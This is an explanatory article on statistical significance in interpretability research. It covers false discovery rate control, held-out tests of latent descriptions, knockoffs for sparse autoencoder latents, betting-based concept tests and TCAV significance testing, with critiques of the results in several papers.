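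The problem remains when some latents are related to the label. Suppose 500 are, and the test detects 400 of them. The other 32,268 produce about 1,613 false positives, so about 80% of the findings are false.

### Correcting for many tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 32,768 tests at 5%, a latent is significant only if its p-value is about 0.0000015 or less. This keeps the probability of even one false positive at or below 5%, however the tests depend on each other, but it misses many real relationships. When the p-values come from null runs, reaching this threshold also takes at least 655,359 runs.

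A more lenient approach controls the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false findings among all findings. The share counts as zero when there are no findings. Benjamini and Hochberg introduced the standard procedure in 1995. For a target rate q, a researcher ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank j whose p-value is at most jq/m, and keeps every result up to that rank.

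Suppose five of ten concepts have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.030 and 0.041, and the other five have p-values above 0.1. With a target of 10%, the limits for the first five ranks are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure keeps five concepts. Bonferroni at 10% keeps only the two with p-values of at most 0.01.

The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. To cover every kind of dependence, divide the target FDR by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. This sum is about 11 for 32,768 tests. The correction matters for TopK SAEs because they limit how many latents can be active at once, so one latent's activation can keep another inactive. The FDR is an average over repetitions of the whole study, so a single list of findings can contain a much larger share of false ones.

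Correcting for multiple comparisons cannot fix a test that measures the wrong thing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes missing corrections from a mismatch between the measurement and the claim. An example of such a mismatch is citing a probe's ability to read a concept from the activations as evidence that the network computes that concept.

### Naming on one half, testing on the other

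These corrections assume that the researcher chose the hypotheses before seeing the test data. In concept extraction, the hypothesis is usually a name that someone chose by looking at examples, so testing the name on the same examples is invalid.

Suppose a latent has no describable pattern, and a researcher looks for a description that separates ten inputs that activate it from ten that don't. A useless description gets each input right with probability 1/2, so it gets at least 17 of the 20 right with probability 0.0013. If the researcher tries 1,000 unrelated useless descriptions, at least one will do this well with probability of about 0.72. Someone who saw only the best description would calculate a p-value of 0.0013. A language model that reads the examples and writes a description is also choosing from a huge number of possible descriptions. Nobody can count them, so a Bonferroni correction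 can't account for this choice.

The remedy is to split the data, using one half to discover and name the concept and the other half to test the name. Researchers should make every choice using only the first half, including the size of the dictionary and the activation level that counts as active. If they use errors in the second half to improve the description, they need a third set of data to test the new version.

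In their study of paraphrases, Huang and colleagues used separate texts for training, for estimating how often each latent is active, for selecting examples, and for evaluation. They also kept a second collection of texts that they did not use to choose their training objective or its settings. Splitting by source text is better than splitting by token because tokens from the same document are not independent.

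To test a description, we can draw 100 items from the second half, tossing a coin each time to decide whether to pick one on which the latent is active or one on which it is inactive. A judge, either a person or a language model, then uses only the description to guess whether the latent is active on each item. If the description is useless, the judge gets each item right with probability 1/2, even if the judge always answers "active".

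| Concepts tested | p-value required (Bonferroni, 5%) | Correct answers required out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 59 |
| 50 | 0.001 | 66 |
| 500 | 0.0001 | 69 |
| 32,768 | 0.0000015 | 74 |

Going from 50 concepts to 32,768 raises the corrected passing threshold by only eight correct answers. But the correction can still cause a moderately good description to fail. If the judge's true accuracy is 65%, the probability of passing is about 91% when the researcher tests one concept but only 46% when the researcher tests 50. Using about 210 items per concept would bring the probability for 50 concepts back to about 90%.

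Passing the test shows that the description helps predict when the latent is active, but not that it is a good description. A judge who gets 59 of 100 items right still gets 41 wrong, so the accuracy is worth reporting alongside the p-value. The result also depends on the choice of inactive items. If they are random words, a latent that responds only to the word "Stark" could pass with the description "surnames". Including other surnames among the inactive items would expose the mistake.

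This test checks for patterns in the data, but it does not show that the network learned them, since descriptions of latents from random networks can also score well.

### How knockoffs work

A held-out test checks one description at a time. Knockoffs are a way to search many latents for those related to a label while controlling the FDR. The procedure has five steps:

1. Record the activation of every latent on a set of labelled inputs.
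2. Generate an artificial copy of each latent, its knockoff, without looking at the labels. Swapping any latents with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged.
3. Train a single classifier to predict the label from the latents and the knockoffs together.
4. For each latent, calculate W, the absolute size of its coefficient minus that of its knockoff.
5. Find the smallest t above zero for which (1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) is at most q. Select every latent with W ≥ t.

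In this test, a null latent adds no information about the label once the other latents are known. Such a latent is interchangeable with its knockoff, so its W is as likely to be positive as negative. The number of latents with W at or below −t therefore estimates how many null latents have W at or above t. Adding 1 makes the estimate slightly pessimistic, which is necessary for the proof. It also means that a 10% target can never produce a list of fewer than ten latents.

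A proper knockoff preserves the correlations between latents, which the simpler method of shuffling each column would destroy. Suppose the latent for "masterpiece" predicts sentiment and a latent for "director" often accompanies it. The classifier may give some weight to "director" because of this correlation. A shuffled copy of "director" would no longer accompany "masterpiece", so it would get less weight, and the original would wrongly look important.

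### Knockoffs for SAE latents

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this procedure to an SAE with 32,768 latents trained on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. The data were 4,096 sentences from SST-2, a collection of film reviews that people labelled as positive or negative. Estimating the covariances requires more sentences than latents, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activation. With a target FDR of 10%, the threshold was 0.158, and the procedure selected 129 of the 512 latents.

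The formula in step 5 limits N, the number of latents with W ≤ −0.158. It requires (1 + N)/129 ≤ 0.1, so 1 + N is at most 12.9 and N is at most 11. Since 129 latents were selected on the positive side and at most 11 were as far below zero, there is decent evidence that most of the selected latents are related to sentiment.

The strength of this evidence depends on the knockoffs. Enkhbayar generated them as if the activations were Gaussian, matching only their means and covariances. But SAE activations are never negative and are zero on most inputs. For instance, the latent with the third-highest W was active on 5% of the sentences. A Gaussian knockoff of this latent would almost never be exactly zero and would often be negative, so swapping the two columns would visibly change the data, which breaks the condition in step 2. Enkhbayar says in the preprint's introduction that the guarantee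 doesn't assume normality, but acknowledges the Gaussian stand-in in the abstract.

Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs*, point out that matching means and covariances is not enough when the features are not Gaussian. This might matter little in practice, because in a large sample the coefficients of a linear classifier depend mainly on covariances. A researcher can test this by choosing a few latents, generating artificial labels from them and counting how many other latents the procedure selects. Enkhbayar reports no such test, but Xu and colleagues ran one with concepts from photographs of celebrities. Knockoffs kept the FDR below the 10% target, whereas ordinary penalised regression usually exceeded it.

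Failing to select a latent doesn't show that it is noise. Enkhbayar concludes that about 75% of the 512 latents are noise or spurious correlations, but the preprint's own figures suggest the share is lower. W was positive for 332 latents and zero or negative for 180. Null latents should be positive and negative equally often, so the excess of 152 is a rough lower estimate of the number of related latents, give or take about 20. That is more than the 129 selected, even before allowing for false findings among them. The procedure can also miss redundant latents. If two latents both track the word "excellent", neither adds much to the other, so the procedure may select neither.

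The preprint also describes latents with strongly negative values as misleading patterns that the procedure correctly rejected. But the method relies on null latents having negative values about half the time, so these values need no special explanation.

Two other figures are less impressive than they look. The selected latents have an average W 5.4 times the average size of W among the rest, but they were selected for having high W. Selecting the top quarter of pure Gaussian noise would give a ratio of about 2. The classifier's 77.4% accuracy was measured on its training sentences. According to the main text, its 1,024 inputs were the 512 latents and their knockoffs. A least-squares classifier with 1,024 columns of pure noise would get about 72% of 4,096 training labels right, although Enkhbayar's penalty would lower this figure. According to a caption, however, the classifier used only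 the selected latents, and the same number of noise columns would give about 57%.

An association with human labels also doesn't show that the network uses a latent, as Enkhbayar acknowledges. A latent that detects "masterpiece" would predict the sentiment of a review even in an untrained network. The result supports a claim about patterns in the data, and only for the 512 most active latents. The single-author preprint covers one layer of one small model with one random seed. Knockoffs are random, so another seed could select different latents. It would be worth repeating the selection and reporting how often each latent passes.

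### When almost every concept passes

Xu and colleagues used knockoffs on image concepts two years before Enkhbayar's work, which Enkhbayar describes as the first application of knockoffs to interpretability. Xu and colleagues also split the data, training a concept-extraction network on one part and selecting concepts on the other.

Their results show a different limit of error control. They coloured pictures of handwritten digits and trained a variational autoencoder, which compresses each picture into a few numbers and rebuilds the picture from them. Knockoffs then selected over 80% of these numbers as relevant to the digit's identity, including ones that seemed to control colour and brightness.

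Xu and colleagues call the selection of colour and brightness false positives, but these may be true findings under their theorem's definition, which counts a concept as unimportant only if its coefficient in the best linear prediction of the label is exactly zero. A learned concept that mostly tracks colour may also carry a little information about shape, and with enough data the test will detect that information. To fix this, they penalised the total size of the coefficients while training the network, so that fewer concepts carried information about the label. The procedure then left out colour and brightness.

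When the network is fixed and can't be retrained, it makes more sense to set a minimum effect size, such as the loss in held-out accuracy after removing the concept, and to report the effect size with the test result. As in Enkhbayar's study, the labels describe the inputs rather than the network's output, so a selected concept is real only in the sense that it is present in the data.

### Testing by betting

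Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, replace the true label with the network's own prediction. The user chooses the concepts, typically about 20, and CLIP's text encoder supplies a direction for each one. The amount of a concept in a picture is the dot product of its direction with the picture's embedding. They test three null hypotheses:

- **Global:** The prediction is independent of the amount of the concept.
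- **Global conditional:** The prediction is independent of the amount of the concept, given the amounts of all the others. For example, "stick" may be related to the prediction "dog" but add nothing once "tail" and "paws" are known.
- **Local:** For one particular picture, fixing the observed amount of the concept, as well as the amounts of some others, does not change the distribution of the prediction.

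Each test is a series of bets against the null hypothesis. Each round of the global test takes two pictures and swaps their concept amounts, giving two artificial pairs of prediction and amount. If the null is true, real and artificial pairs have the same distribution. The bettor uses earlier rounds to build a score that should be higher for real pairs, then stakes part of the current wealth on the real pairs scoring higher. Wealth starts at 1, and each round multiplies it by 1 + vκ, where v is the share staked and κ, between −1 and 1, is the payoff.

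Under the null, the average payoff is zero, so the probability that wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. Rejecting at that point gives a test at the 5% level. If the bettor always stakes half and the payoff is always 0.5, wealth grows by 25% per round and reaches 20 after 14 rounds, or 28 pictures. Unlike with an ordinary p-value, the researcher can check the wealth after every round without inflating the error rate. Stronger dependence usually leads to faster rejection, so Teneggi and Sulam rank concepts by rejection time, but the ranking has no guarantee.

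To control the FDR over m concepts at level α, the testing procedure raises the required wealth to m/α for the first rejection, m/(2α) for the second and so on. With 20 concepts at 5%, the first three thresholds are 400, 200 and about 133, and the first matches the Bonferroni threshold. Unlike the basic Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, it needs no assumption about how the tests depend on each other.

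The conditional and local tests require samples from distributions that are unknown for real embeddings. Teneggi and Sulam estimate these distributions from the data, so the guarantee is approximate, as it is with estimated knockoffs. Accurate estimates are easier to get for 20 concepts than for thousands of latents.

The tests controlled false positives on synthetic data, including pictures of coloured digits in which the number of red threes was independent of some other digits. The evidence from photographs is weaker. For each of ten animal classes, Teneggi and Sulam tested ten common attributes and ten absent ones. On average, the global test placed 6.5 of the common attributes in its top ten and the conditional test placed 5.7, compared with 5 for a random ranking. These averages don't measure the error rate, because a classifier may legitimately rely on the absence of an attribute,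 such as stripes.

A rejection shows that the network's predictions vary with the concept, which is better evidence that the network uses the concept than an association between the concept and the labels. But the concept may only be correlated with something else the network uses. If the classifier relies on water and ducks usually appear on water, its predictions will depend on "duck" even if it doesn't use ducks. The conditional test can correct this if "water" is on the user's list of concepts, but otherwise it can still reject for "duck".

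### Significance tests for concept vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduces TCAV, a method that tests the network's response more directly. The researcher trains a linear classifier to separate the network's activations for examples of a concept, such as pictures of striped objects, from its activations for random pictures. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents the concept. For each zebra picture, the researcher then calculates whether a tiny step along this vector would raise the network's score for "zebra". The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which it would.

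Even a random set of pictures gives a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the classifier, typically 500 times, with a different random set each time. They then use a t-test, with a Bonferroni correction for two tests, to check whether the average score differs from 0.5.

This test protects against meaningless concepts less well than it seems to, because every rerun uses the same concept pictures. Even an arbitrary set of pictures has its own average activation, so it can give a similar vector each time and a score consistently a little above or below 0.5. If the average score is 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, 500 reruns give a p-value of about 0.00001. A researcher could make almost any concept significant by adding reruns.

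In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) tested colours on the class "apron" and textures on "great white shark". They expected no effect, but every concept was significant under the t-test. They then tried a different test, which shuffles the labels marking which pictures show the concept, trains a new vector and repeats this 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled vectors whose scores are at least as far from 0.5 as the real vector's score. This gave false positives for 5% of the colours and 13% of the textures, and for none after a Bonferroni correction. They also used a larger step to compute the score, so the improvement may not come entirely from the new test. It is also not certain that the network ignores colour when it recognises aprons.

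*Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a later version of the t-test that compares the concept's scores with those of vectors trained to separate two random sets, and requires p < 0.01. This version measures how meaningless vectors score instead of assuming they score 0.5. It still reuses the same concept pictures in every run, so shuffling seems safer.

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) shows that the score for a neutral concept can also remain unstable however much data the researcher collects. More pictures make the vector more precise, but if the true effect is zero, tiny errors still determine whether the effect on each zebra picture counts as positive. The paper replaces this yes-or-no count with a smooth function that gives about 1/2 for effects near zero.

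TCAV provides evidence about whether a network uses a concept vector, because it calculates how the output responds when the activations change in that vector's direction. However, the vector may not match the concept it is named after. If most of the striped examples also show grassland, the vector may partly represent grassland, and we could not tell from a significant score which of the two the network relies on.

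### Which claims the tests support

| Test | Null hypothesis | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out description | The description is unrelated to when the latent is active | The pattern is in the data |
| Knockoffs with labels | The latent or concept adds nothing about the label, given the others | The pattern is in the data |
| Betting on predictions | The prediction does not depend on the concept, in general or given the others | The network's output varies with the concept, which is partial evidence of use |
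| TCAV with shuffled labels | The score is no further from 0.5 than for a vector from shuffled pictures | The network's output is sensitive to the direction |

None of these tests supports the claim that a network learned a concept, because none compares the network with an untrained one. A researcher could make this comparison by repeating the whole analysis on copies of the network with randomised weights. For Enkhbayar's study, that would mean training an SAE on each randomised copy of Pythia-70M, running the knockoff procedure on the same reviews and counting the selected latents. The count could well be high, since words such as "masterpiece" predict sentiment on their own.
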